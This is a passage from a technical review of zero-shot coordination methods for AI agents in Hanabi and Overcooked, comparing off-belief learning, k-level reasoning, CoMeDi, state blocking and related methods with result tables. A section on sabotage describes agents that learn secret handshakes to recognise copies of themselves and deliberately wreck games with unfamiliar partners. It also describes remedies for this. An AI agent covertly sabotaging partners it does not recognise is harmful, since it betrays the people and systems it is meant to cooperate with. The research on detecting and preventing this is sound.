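| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents rely only on the literal content of hints, yet they get further in Hanabi than one might expect. They knew both the colour and rank of more than 60 percent of the cards they played. For another 28 percent they knew only the rank, and these cards were typically safe to play whatever their colour. When hint tokens ran low late in a game and the team had lives to spare, the agents sometimes risked playing a card they knew nothing about.

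Higher-level conventions develop from a habit at level 1. A level-1 agent that wants its partner to play a card has to reveal both colour and rank, and it starts with whichever hint is more likely to give the partner a known playable card. The order of the hints therefore depends on the cards, and the next belief model learns this pattern. As a result, a level-2 agent can often infer from the first hint that a card is playable and act without waiting for the second. Later levels build on this, and the convention gap grows at each one. Hu and colleagues contrast this consistent path with self-play, where each agent adapts to its partner's accidental biases.

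Going above level 2 did not consistently improve scores with outside partners. Most of the improvement with the human proxy came at level 2, and in three-player games the score with the proxy peaked at that level (14.09). Level 2 also scored best with the rank-hinting agent.

In practice, uniqueness also weakens at higher levels. The difference between self-play and cross-play grew from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4, and in the cat-and-dog game the higher levels diverged between runs. In that game, an exact level-2 agent should remove the barrier, as a level-1 agent does. But level-1 players rarely use the light, so a level-2 agent has few examples from which to learn what it means. If an estimation error makes one animal seem more than 52.5 percent likely, Bob starts guessing, and an arbitrary code can return. Hu and colleagues attribute the divergence to such rarely visited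 situations and suggest a higher temperature.

### K-level reasoning

Off-belief learning resembles k-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory. A level-0 player acts at random, and each higher level plays a best response to the level below, which is the policy that earns the most against it. In the related cognitive-hierarchy model, each level plays a best response to a mixture of all the levels below. Experiments usually find that people reason through one to three of these steps.

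Both models assume a lower-level partner when predicting future actions as well as when interpreting past ones. At level 1, Alice in the cat-and-dog game expects Bob to act at random even after she has shown him the pet, so she bails out. In Hu and colleagues' runs, the cognitive-hierarchy agents never learned to remove the barrier. They bailed out at level 1 and used arbitrary light codes at higher levels. Similarly, a level-1 k-level agent in Hanabi scores about 4 points with a copy of itself, compared with 21 for off-belief learning, because it has learned that giving hints is pointless when its partner acts at random.

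In 2020, Hu and colleagues tried both models in Hanabi before settling on Other-Play, and could not make either work. Cognitive hierarchies never scored above 2.48 points in cross-play over five levels. K-level agents did somewhat better, but their scores rose at odd levels and fell at even ones, ranging from 0.50 to 6.87 over ten levels. Training took days. The researchers thought the failure unsurprising, since both methods must also fail in the lever game.

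Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, tried again. They trained one set of agents in the usual way, with 24 hours for each level before the next began. For another set, they trained all five levels at once for a total of 24 hours, and each level regularly received the latest version of the one below. The table compares cross-play scores:

| Level | 2020 attempt | One level after another, 2022 | All levels at once, 2022 |
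|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.82 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10.08 | 15.67 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 13.10 | 20.67 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 14.18 | 21.05 |
| 5 | 6.14 | 17.17 | 22.14 |

Much of the improvement must have come from details of the training setup other than simultaneous training, because the conventional procedure already scored 11 points more at level 5 than it had in 2020. Training all levels at once added another 5 points and took a fifth of the time.

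Cui and colleagues attribute those 5 points to training with a partner that has stopped learning. An agent that trains with one such partner for a day can learn that partner's peculiarities. Level-5 agents trained this way scored 22.77 with their own level-4 partner but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. With simultaneous training, the score fell only from 23.47 to 23.16. The agents trained with finished partners also lost all their lives more often with unfamiliar partners, in about 20 percent of games instead of 0.4 percent, although this rate varied greatly between runs. In over 90 percent of the losing moves that the researchers checked, the agent had estimated that playing the card would be beneficial.

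A partner that is still learning acts more randomly and keeps changing, so its actions reveal less about its cards. To test this, the researchers trained belief models on games played by a finished level-1 agent and by ten snapshots from its training. The prediction error was 1.58 for the finished agent and 1.70 for the snapshots. An agent training with such a partner therefore has to rely more on what hints literally reveal. A high entropy coefficient also keeps partners random during training, so it may help for a similar reason.

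Cui and colleagues also trained a best response to a mixture of all levels, with most of the weight on the top two. This agent scored 23.29 in cross-play and 16.59 with a human proxy. They list 16.00 for level 4 of off-belief learning with the proxy, but the original paper reported 16.76, so neither method is clearly better on that test. Simultaneous training also improved the cognitive hierarchy, which scored 21.42. It still did worse than k-level reasoning, probably because even its highest level trained mostly with weak partners whose hints were unreliable.

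### What designers still have to agree on

Zero-shot coordination forbids prior agreement between designers, but off-belief learning at level 1 requires little agreement on the base policy. Hu and colleagues proved that every base policy that ignores private information leads to the same grounded belief, so two designers could choose different policies of this kind and still get matching agents. In k-level reasoning, by contrast, the exact choice of level 0 can change the result.

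The objection is stronger at higher levels because designers also have to agree on how many levels to train. A level-5 agent paired with a level-1 agent does worse than two level-1 agents. In games with simultaneous moves, the artificial order of the players can also change the result. Treutlein and colleagues would let designers share high-level ideas but not parameters, and "use off-belief learning, level 4" includes both. Designers would still have to agree on much less than if they had to settle what every hint means.

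Fukushima and colleagues describe even the level-1 belief in Hanabi as close to a literal reading but not identical to one. One likely reason is that a random player chooses among the legal moves, and a hand with fewer colours allows fewer hints, so the choice of hint reveals slightly more than the hint's content. The effect on compatibility seems small, since the five released level-1 agents averaged 20.90 points with each other.

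### The belief model and off-team learning

Off-belief learning needs a belief model for every level and a simulator that can start from any imagined hand, so it takes a lot of compute. In Forkel and colleagues' tests, it took about six times as long as IPPO with a high entropy coefficient, and IPPO scored slightly higher. K-level reasoning needs neither a belief model nor such a simulator.

The belief model can also be wrong because it learns from different games than the ones it is used in. At level 1, it learns from games between random players, who score close to zero, but training then uses it in games that reach about 20 points. Training it on the better games would not help, because it would then learn what the better player's actions reveal, while the method requires what those actions would have revealed if a random player had taken them.

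Cui, Hu and colleagues, in *Off-Team Learning*, propose a way round this:

1. The better policy plays the real game, so the model sees the situations it will face later.
2. On each turn, the program draws an imagined hand from the current belief model.
3. The base policy takes the next action in the imagined game, and the model learns from the result.

The researchers deliberately made the problem worse by testing the idea in a harder version of Hanabi, with two lives and no check on whether the imagined hands were possible. The ordinary belief model produced a valid hand on only about 83 percent of turns, compared with over 99.5 percent for the new one. The level 1 cross-play score rose from 16.71 to 21.15 without the check, and from 20.17 to 21.05 with it.

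A second technique applies the same reinterpretation to the agent's own training, so the agent can practise with other partners without adopting their conventions. Each level plays with itself and with the levels directly above and below it. In standard Hanabi, the cross-play score of ordinary off-belief learning peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. With both techniques, the score kept rising and reached 24.30. The paper describes the methods as rough approximations that aren't guaranteed to reach the exact solution.

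*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) takes another approach to unfamiliar partners. It trains one belief model on games played by several Other-Play policies and tests the model on policies not used in training.

### Coordinating too little

Muglich and colleagues call arbitrary symmetry breaking a form of "over-coordination" because it makes adapting harder for a new partner. Grounded agents have the opposite problem of not using helpful regularities, even ones that both partners could easily recognise.

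Suppose Alice and Bob play the cat-and-dog game ten times and see the result after each round. Level-1 agents treat every past use of the light as random, so they remove the barrier each time and earn 50 points in total. Two people might try the light in the first round. Bob's guess would earn 0 on average, but afterwards both would know what the light had meant. If they kept that meaning, they would earn 10 in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 90.

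Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions in the middle of a game, and that off-belief learning cannot do this. Training further levels does not change this, because all the conventions are still fixed before the first meeting. But the people in the example also expect a signal to keep its meaning, and that expectation does not come from the rules. The two-stage lever game showed that when there are only two options, the structure of a game may give no reason to prefer repeating to switching.

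*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) argues that methods designed to avoid conventions can also do badly with partners who already have them. The Hanabi results partly support this. With the rank-hinting agent, level 1 averages only 10.83, and even level 4 scores only 14.46. But level 4 scores 21.78 with the colour-hinting agent, so the higher levels cope well when a partner's habits happen to resemble their own.

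The second off-team technique can narrow the difference if recordings of the partner exist. With 3,200 recorded games, the score with the rank-hinting agent rose from 14.47 to 15.66, and the score with the human proxy rose from 16.19 to 16.64. The first gain is within the measurement error, and the second is only slightly outside it. Cui and colleagues suggest that a best response to several levels could also adapt during a game, because it must work out which kind of partner it has. It would then have some flexibility among conventions it met in training, but it could not establish a new one.

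In *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans without learning directly from them*, Hu, Wu and Foerster report that many Hanabi players found off-belief agents more intuitive than earlier ones, though this is the developers' own account. Fukushima and Puphal compared people's and agents' conventions in situations that both encounter. The average difference in convention gap between people and agents fell from 15.9 percentage points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2, and further levels brought no clear improvement. The agents also rarely enter the situations where people's conventions are strongest. Plays that follow a hint about a different card make up about 4 percent of people's plays and 0.5 percent of level 5 agents' plays.

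## Training against diverse partners

Agents that avoid conventions can do badly with partners who already follow one. A designer can instead prepare an agent for many conventions at once. The usual recipe, known as population-based training, has two steps:

1. Train a set of partners that follow different conventions, then stop their learning.
2. Train one new agent π as a best response to all of them, so that it maximises E[J(π, π′)], the average return with a partner π′ drawn at random from the set.

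An agent with memory can watch what its partner does and adjust. In the ten-round driving game, it could start on the left and switch to the right after one collision.

In the single-round lever game, an agent has no time to adjust to its partner. Self-play partners never pull the 0.9-point lever, so the best response to a set of them is whichever 1-point lever is most common. That lever will probably be different in another designer's set, so two such best responses match about one time in nine, no more often than ordinary self-play agents. Training more partners doesn't help. Even if a set had one partner for each of the ten levers, the best response would still be a 1-point lever.

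This method also needs partners with different conventions, and training them from separate random seeds does not guarantee that. In Hanabi, separate runs with an unusually high entropy coefficient learn compatible policies, so a new agent trained with those partners would learn little about other conventions.

Training one agent against a varied set of partners can keep it from learning to adapt to each one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* tested best responses in a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, Bob guesses the number or passes, and then he learns the answer. Bob could work out Alice's code within a few rounds. But as the number of training partners grew, the single best response settled on one fixed way of playing that suited everyone moderately well. According to the paper,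 adapting is harder to learn than this compromise because it requires memory and several strategies. Its remedy is to train a separate best response for each group of similar partners. In the Counter Circuit kitchen of Overcooked, increasing the number of partners from 5 to 75 improved the single best response, but it improved the set of separate best responses more.

### What counts as a different convention

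Fictitious co-play, introduced in 2021, is a widely used version of this approach. It trains a new agent with self-play agents from several seeds and with copies of them saved earlier in training. The early copies teach the new agent to work with unskilled partners. But an unskilled partner may follow the same convention as a skilled one, so the variety of conventions still depends on the seeds. In the game where four agents must reach four different goals, Kang and colleagues trained ten seeds and saved three copies of each. If every seed settles on one assignment of agents to goals, these 30 partners cover at most 10 of the 24 assignments. Fictitious co-play raised the cross-play score from 77 to 236, still far below its self-play score of 987.

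Training with different random seeds also tends to produce conventions that are easy to find. Sriraman and colleagues built a matching game with four equally rewarding conventions, which contained one, one, two and six compatible actions. Most self-play runs found the convention with six actions. When they grouped the partners by convention and weighted each group equally in training, the best response scored up to 40 percent more with test partners spread evenly across the four conventions.

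A designer can also specify which differences between partners matter. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) does this with MAP-Elites, a search method that keeps the best agent found for each type of behaviour. The differences are then not left to chance, but the designer has to know in advance which types of behaviour are worth separating.

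Statistical methods avoid that requirement by rewarding policies for being measurably different. Trajectory diversity (TrajeDi) compares policies' full trajectories, while ADAP compares their action probabilities in each state. Both can reward harmless differences, such as which side of a counter the cooks walk around, as if they were new conventions.

Sarkar and colleagues show the consequences in a small game called Blind Bandits. Two players each choose left or right k times without seeing the other's choices. They earn S if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left. They earn G if the first player starts with right, the second ends with right, and every choice in between is left. Any other sequence earns nothing.

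With k = 3, random players earn S in a quarter of games and G in one game out of 64. If the first player starts at random while everyone else is still exploring, going left earns S/2 on average and going right earns G/32, so self-play moves toward S unless G is more than 16 times as large. Many different sequences earn S, and ADAP can satisfy its diversity requirement by learning two of them. Its two policies almost always both ended at S, even though they were perfectly compatible.

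Low cross-play return is a more direct test of difference. Suppose the second policy's reward is its self-play return minus its cross-play return with the first policy. A policy that earns S both in self-play and with the first policy is then rewarded S − S = 0, while one that earns G in self-play and 0 with the first policy is rewarded G − 0 = G. The second policy that Sarkar and colleagues trained consistently earned G. Searching for different partners can therefore also uncover a convention that ordinary training misses.

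### How agents learn to sabotage

Rewarding a low cross-play return can train agents to recognise unfamiliar partners and play badly with them on purpose. Suppose a task has only one workable convention, which scores 10, and the cross-play penalty has a weight of 0.5. An agent that plays normally with everyone gets 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. An agent that plays normally with its own copies but ruins the game for strangers gets nearly 10, and its low cross-play return makes it look as if it has learned a new convention.

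Such agents recognise each other by what Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. For example, one cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start, where a copy of the same agent would pick it up. If its partner leaves the plate there, the first cook stops working. The handshake takes a few seconds in self-play and makes the cross-play score collapse. Hanabi agents can sabotage a game even more quickly by playing cards that are known to be unplayable.

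A best response trained with saboteurs learns little that is useful, because no strategy scores well with a partner that refuses to cooperate. People are also unlikely to start a game with the required handshake.

### Mixed-play in CoMeDi

CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' method, trains conventions one after another. The first, π₁, comes from ordinary self-play. Each later policy πₙ maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α J(πₙ, π\*) + β J_M(πₙ, π\*)

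where π\* is the earlier convention that scores best with πₙ. A new policy is redundant if even one existing convention already works well with it, so the penalty applies to the best match and not to the average. The last term is the return from mixed-play, which removes the advantage of a handshake. A mixed-play episode works as follows:

1. The program picks a random moment at which the first phase will end.
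2. Until then, each player's every move comes from either πₙ or π\*, chosen at random. The agent does not learn from these moves.
3. From that moment on, πₙ plays both seats, and the agent learns from the rewards as in self-play.

The second phase therefore starts from situations that self-play, cross-play or a mixture of the two could have produced. A cook that sees the plate untouched can no longer conclude that its partner is a stranger. If it ruins the kitchen, it may then have to play there with its own copy.

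One test of the effect used Balance Beam, a game in which two players stand on a line of five positions. On each of two turns, both must move one or two steps. They gain a point for landing on the same position, lose a little for landing apart, and lose more for stepping off the line, so a perfect score is 2. The first convention resembled a hand-written program that breaks ties by moving right, so a useful second convention would work well with a program that breaks ties by moving left.

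| Weight of mixed-play, β | Self-play | Cross-play with first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with left-moving program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

The agent trained without mixed-play deliberately stepped off the line when paired with unfamiliar partners. Too much mixed-play led the agent to copy the first convention exactly in 24 percent of cross-play games. An intermediate amount gave a perfect self-play score and the best result with the left-moving program.

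### CoMeDi with people

For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions and trained one agent on them. This agent was not an ordinary best response. It practised with itself while also learning to imitate the moves of all eight conventions. Twenty-five paid participants then played two 40-second rounds with each of four agents in two kitchens. These are the average numbers of soups served:

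| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Same method without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

An expert human partner, who played in person with eight other people, averaged 3.25 in Coordination Ring. CoMeDi clearly outscored the other agents there, but its lead over the expert was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

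Knowing several conventions may explain only part of that lead. The CoMeDi agent also did better when paired with its own copy in Coordination Ring, serving 5.36 soups compared with 3.47 for the self-play agent. When the researchers classified how people played in that kitchen, 20 of the 25 were closest to the first convention, which self-play had found, yet the self-play agent still did worst with them. Sarkar and colleagues attribute CoMeDi's advantage partly to coping better when people depart from a convention, which fits the evidence that unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble in Overcooked. In Cramped Room, by contrast, nobody was closest to the first convention. Sixteen people were closest to the fifth and eight to the second, so finding more conventions probably mattered more there.

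The agent had no memory, and one participant complained that it sometimes broke an established rhythm. It could also pick up an onion and then stand still if the person didn't fetch a plate. Results with programs as partners were less consistent. In Asymmetric Advantages, CoMeDi served 2.94 soups with an agent trained to suit a model of human play, while plain self-play served 4.52.

Mixed-play also relies on handshakes reducing the agents' reward. If agents can exchange a signal at every step without losing reward, they can re-identify each other after the switch to self-play, and sabotage becomes worthwhile again.

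### Making sabotage impossible or irrational

At about the same time, another group developed a remedy for use in Hanabi, called adversarial diversity or ADVERSITY. It also trains policies for high self-play and low cross-play scores, but borrows an idea from off-belief learning. During training, the program replaces the real history of a cross-play game with an imagined one that fits the same observations and could have come from self-play. The agent therefore can't tell from its observations whether it is in self-play or cross-play.

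Sarkar and colleagues expect this method to beat CoMeDi in Hanabi. They argue that it would not work in Overcooked because both cooks see the whole kitchen, which leaves no hidden information to reinterpret, and because some situations that arise with a stranger could never occur in self-play.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* starts from a general definition of sabotage that does not depend on hidden information. An agent may pursue any goal, including a low score with some other agent, but only with a policy that is a best response to at least one possible partner. In the driving game, keeping right is allowed even when it causes a collision, because it is the best response to someone who keeps right. If the game had a third action, parking across the road, that took a point from both drivers whatever the other did, the rule would exclude it because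 it is never the best response to any partner.

Rational policy gradient enforces the rule by giving each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent learns only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator works towards the other goal, such as making two agents incompatible, but can pursue it only by changing what its agent learns. It first calculates how the agent's weights would change after a training step with it:

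θ′ = θ + ∇U(θ, θᴹ)

Here θ and θᴹ are the weights of the agent and the manipulator, and U is their joint return. The manipulator then adjusts θᴹ so that the agents, with their new weights θ′, come closer to the goal. After training, the designer discards the manipulators.

In Cramped Room, the paper's CoMeDi agents scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. Agents trained for low cross-play scores without a safeguard scored 240 and 1.25. Both sets of agents stood in front of the plates so that an unfamiliar partner could not finish a dish, so mixed-play had failed to prevent sabotage. The version with manipulators scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play, and the paper concludes that this kitchen has very little real diversity.

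Two details complicate that conclusion. The method gives agents a little practice with each other so that they don't fail merely because they are strangers, and this practice may also have made them more compatible. In the same kitchen, Cramped Room, the researchers also used a manipulator to find a rational partner that cut an ordinary self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The self-play agent expected both cooks to circle clockwise, but this partner circled counterclockwise. So Cramped Room does have conflicting conventions, but agents with broader training can handle both.

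Training with manipulators also helped agents play with partners from other methods. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 were completely incompatible with those trained at 0.05, although agents within each group often learned the same strategy. A high entropy coefficient can therefore make runs of the same program agree without preparing them for other partners. Agents trained with manipulators played nearly perfectly with partners from every method tested when their job was to take the onions their partner passed.

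### Varying the task instead of the partner

Training a separate set of partners for every task takes a lot of compute, and the resulting agent may perform well only on that task. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) replace the set of partners with self-play on a huge range of tasks. The agent π maximises E[J(π, π, m)], where m is a task drawn at random.

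A small test game places two agents on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares. The team loses 1 point every step and gains 3 points for each step that the agents occupy different green squares. If the layout is fixed, self-play agents can learn "red goes up, blue goes down" without responding to each other's movements. If the starting points and green squares change every episode, that routine stops working, and an agent has to notice where its partner is going.

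Agents trained on random layouts scored 0.931 out of 1 with partners they had not trained with, on a layout they had never seen. An ideal partner would score 0.955, because the agents need three steps to get into place. They also did well on 100 new layouts. Agents trained with fictitious co-play did better than ordinary self-play agents on their training layout, but failed when the researchers changed the positions.

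Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens and trained agents for 3 billion steps. In their study with people, these agents scored higher than agents from population-based training, and participants rated them above the agents from all the other methods.

Training on varied tasks can only remove conventions that depend on the details of one layout. Even if a designer generated a billion different roads, drivers from separate training runs could still disagree on every road about which side to use.

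Kang and colleagues' *state blocking* creates variety within a single task. It trains two policies side by side. One policy sees a blocked state, taken from earlier play, and pays a penalty for coming near it:

r̃ = r − α / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε)

where s′ is the state reached, s̃ is the blocked state, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a cook's usual route is blocked, the policy has to find another. The other policy, which the researchers keep, earns the ordinary reward. It plays half its games with its own copies and half with the blocked policy, without being told what is blocked.

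Blocking the only place to pick up a plate would produce a useless partner, so the program estimates ΔV, the drop in the team's expected return from blocking each state. It then chooses states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). It raises β from 0 to 1 during training, so it chooses states uniformly at first and later avoids the most damaging blocks.

These are the cross-play scores that Kang and colleagues measured with ten seeds per method:

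| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment cooperation | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Cross-environment cooperation beat fictitious co-play in only one of the four kitchens, despite training for 100 times as many steps. Its task is harder because a single policy has to work in every kitchen, but the result doesn't support the view that varying the tasks generally works better than varying the partners.

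State blocking also raised the self-play score in Counter Circuit from 158 to 246, so some of its advantage comes from finding a better way to cook. The varied partners also matter, because the cross-play score in that kitchen fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked policy. In a study with 40 people, state blocking scored highest in all five original kitchens and caused the fewest collisions per soup.

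The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Kang and colleagues tuned the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, but trained every method with an entropy coefficient of 0.01. Forkel and colleagues found improvements in Overcooked with coefficients up to 0.50, so a stronger self-play baseline may exist.

### Partners that can also adapt

An agent trained as a best response to partners with fixed conventions learns to follow them, even when a partner could be led to a better convention. Suppose two hunters play the stag hunt for 20 rounds, and the team scores 2 points a round if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt rabbits and 0 if they mismatch. If the partner starts with rabbits, an agent that follows gets the team 20 points. An agent that insists on stag for three rounds gets 34 if the partner then switches, and 17 if the partner never does and the agent gives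 in. Insisting scores higher on average if more than about 18 percent of partners would switch. An agent that has trained only with partners who never switch has no incentive to insist.

Sriraman and colleagues' ConventionPlay supplies such partners in three stages:

1. It trains 30 to 40 ordinary self-play agents and groups them into conventions by their cross-play scores.
2. It trains adaptive partners, each as a best response to agents from only some of the conventions. Every partner can follow at least two conventions, but none can follow all of them.
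3. It trains the final agent as a best response to the fixed and adaptive partners together.

In the second stage, partners differ in which conventions they can follow, so the agent has to test what its current partner can do and settle for the best convention they can both follow. Without these limits, the agent could always use the best convention.

The experiments used three games in which the conventions had different values. In the first, players choose one of eight actions in each of 20 rounds and score when their choices match. In the second, they meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they build an object in one of five ways and share out the tools. The table shows the agents' return with each type of partner as a share of the best possible return with that partner, with fictitious co-play first and ConventionPlay second.

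| Game | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-written adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 95% / 86% | 39% / 81% | 49% / 51% |
| Landmarks | 87% / 97% | 75% / 91% | 63% / 78% |
| Task-Relay | 53% / 63% | 18% / 67% | 28% / 68% |

In the matching game, ConventionPlay lost nine points with fixed partners because it kept trying alternatives for three to six rounds, while most other agents copied the partner within three. It gained almost nothing with the hand-written partners in that game, perhaps because each would switch to only one other action, which ConventionPlay had to find by chance.

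In Task-Relay, many of the other agents got stuck with adaptive partners because each side waited for the other to choose. K-level agents with five levels achieved 4 percent of the possible return with trained adaptive partners. Fictitious co-play averaged 18 percent, but its five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

All the partners in these tests were programs, and the researchers set the number of conventions for ConventionPlay in advance. In the game with four conventions of unequal size, grouping the partners helped less when this number was wrong, but it still worked better than training on the ungrouped partners for every number they tried.

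## Learning a convention that others already use

Training with many different partners prepares an agent for conventions that nobody can predict, but often the convention can be observed in advance. Watching British traffic for a few seconds, for example, is enough to learn that cars there keep left. A driving program trained by self-play in a simulator never sees that traffic, so it may well learn to keep right.

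### A few observations and a lot of practice

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, gave a newcomer a simulator and a small set of records, each pairing a situation s with the action a that a member of the group took in it. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the recorded actions, but the records cover few situations and give the network little information about the others. Self-play covers far more situations but may settle on the wrong convention.

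Observationally augmented self-play combines the two. During self-play, each agent i maximises

J(π) + λ Σ log πⁱ(a | s)

The sum runs over the records for agent i and grows as the policy makes the recorded actions more likely. The weight λ sets how much the sum counts relative to the team's return.

The driving game shows why one record can be enough. Suppose both drivers keep right with probability p, and each has a single record of someone keeping right. If one driver becomes slightly more likely to keep right, that driver's objective changes at the rate

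2p − 1 + λ/p

Without the record, the drivers settle on the right only if p starts above 0.5. With λ = 0.1, p only has to start above 0.36, and with λ above 0.125, they settle on the right from any starting point. The record determines which side they choose, while they learn everything else about driving through self-play.

The extra term can also do harm. With λ = 0.1 and a low starting point, the drivers get stuck at a compromise where they keep right in 14 percent of games, which would not be stable without the record. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest lowering λ to zero during training to rule out such outcomes, although a fixed λ of 1 caused no visible trouble in their experiments. They also proved that, for a simpler learner that uses the records only to set its starting policy, records never reduce the set of starting points that lead to the group's convention, and some records enlarge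 it. The proof covers games in which a player who moves closer to a convention gives the partner a reason to do the same.

The method needs so few records because it assumes that the group's members already play well together. There are countless ways to behave in traffic, but few in which everyone's behaviour fits together, and the method only needs enough records to tell those few apart. People who play badly or inconsistently would break this assumption, and the experiments used only programs as partners.

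In the first experiment, ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals, gaining 1 point for each goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Twenty self-play runs produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Twenty recorded actions, two per agent, were enough to guide a newcomer to the group's side of the road, but cloning those actions did not produce a competent driver.

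In the second, a speaker saw which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, which had to go there. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes with a different symbol for each landmark. Cloning worked for the speaker, which only had to match three landmarks with three symbols. With fewer than 1,024 records, it failed badly for the listener, which also had to navigate. Combined training gave high scores with relatively few records.

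The third experiment was a stag hunt on an eight-by-eight grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a plant, and each agent earned 5 points if both reached the stag together. Ordinary self-play never produced joint hunting, so the researchers changed the rewards to create a group of hunters. Newcomers then trained with the original rewards and a moderate number of records of the hunters' behavior. They often learned to hunt, and on average they scored more than pairs that had trained together without records. Observation can therefore also help agents that would otherwise miss the best convention, if others have already found it.

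### Separating the rules from the partner's habits

A driver who moves from France to Britain has to change sides but does not have to learn again how to steer. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built this division into the network. The agent's policy with partner i is

πᵢ(a | s) = g(a | s) hᵢ(a | z) / Zᵢ

The task module g is the same for all partners, and each partner has its own module hᵢ. The task module passes the partner module a summary z of the situation, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

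Nothing in this formula forces the rules into one module and the conventions into the other. Training therefore adds a penalty for the distance between the task module and the average policy over all n training partners:

Σ | g(a | s) − (1/n) Σ πᵢ(a | s) |

where the outer sum runs over the actions and the inner one over the partners.

Suppose two players each pull one of four levers and score if they pull the same good one. Levers 2 and 4 are good, and half the training partners use lever 2 while the other half use lever 4. The task module then gives each of these levers a probability of one half and rules out the other two. The agent starts a new partner module, with no preferences, for each new partner, so its first pull matches the partner's half the time, compared with a quarter for an agent that picks among all four at random. Further practice with this partner only has to settle which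 of the two levers to use. If just one lever were good, the task module would find it on its own.

For a new task with old partners, the researchers keep the partner modules fixed, retrain the task module with half of the partners, and test the agent with the other half. This can work only if partners keep their habits in the unchanged parts of the task.

Shih and colleagues tested whether people do this by having 23 pairs play a lever game of this kind without talking. In one situation with two good levers, 13 pairs scored on their first try. After five tries the task changed, but this situation kept the same two good levers, and 22 pairs scored on their first try after the change. In another situation the good levers were new, and only 11 pairs scored on their first try, about as many as would be expected if each player picked one of the two good levers at random.

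Agents with the penalty generally adapted best to new partners in a larger lever game, a block-placing task and a tiny one-colour version of Hanabi. But in the tests with new tasks, the partners were hand-written programs designed to keep their conventions. The method also requires the partner's identity and more training for each new partner.

### Fitting in with Hanabi players

A newcomer can observe plenty of human play in the records from the public Hanabi website. Researchers usually use such records to train a clone of human play, then train an agent as a best response to the clone. Fukushima and Puphal trace the use of clones in place of people to 2019 work in Overcooked by Micah Carroll and colleagues. Fictitious co-play, introduced two years later, was designed to work without human data.

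*Other-Play* and CoMeDi both had small tests with people, but neither agent had learned from records of human play. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two Hanabi agents that had learned from such records. One was a best response to a clone of human play, and the other, piKL3, also searched ahead. When paired with a range of unfamiliar players, both agents did better than human experts with more than 500 hours of experience. To keep people from recognising the agents, everyone had a random username and the agents waited longer before moves they were less sure of. With expert partners, human experts still did clearly better than the agents, though each group played few of these games. Two-player Hanabi with standard rules is also not especially popular with advanced players, and many people mostly play with partners they know.

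Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore offer human proxies as standard test partners. They made two proxies for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player Hanabi, in two steps:

1. They trained clones on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website.
2. They let the clones practise by self-play with IPPO, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone.

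The training loss in the second step is

(1 − λ) L + λ D(clone ‖ proxy)

where L is the ordinary IPPO loss and D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities are from the clone's. Practice made the proxies much more reliable. The two-player clones had scored zero in 11 and 18 percent of games with their own copies, and the three-player clones in 76 and 66 percent. The proxies scored zero in less than half a percent.

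Researchers who enter the challenge may train on only 3,079 human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. They cannot download the proxies. They register an experiment in advance and get 1,000 games over the internet. These are the average scores with the proxies:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
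| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Proxy method, open games only | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| IPPO | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Best response to a clone of all games* | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| *The proxies themselves* | 22.76 | 20.86 |

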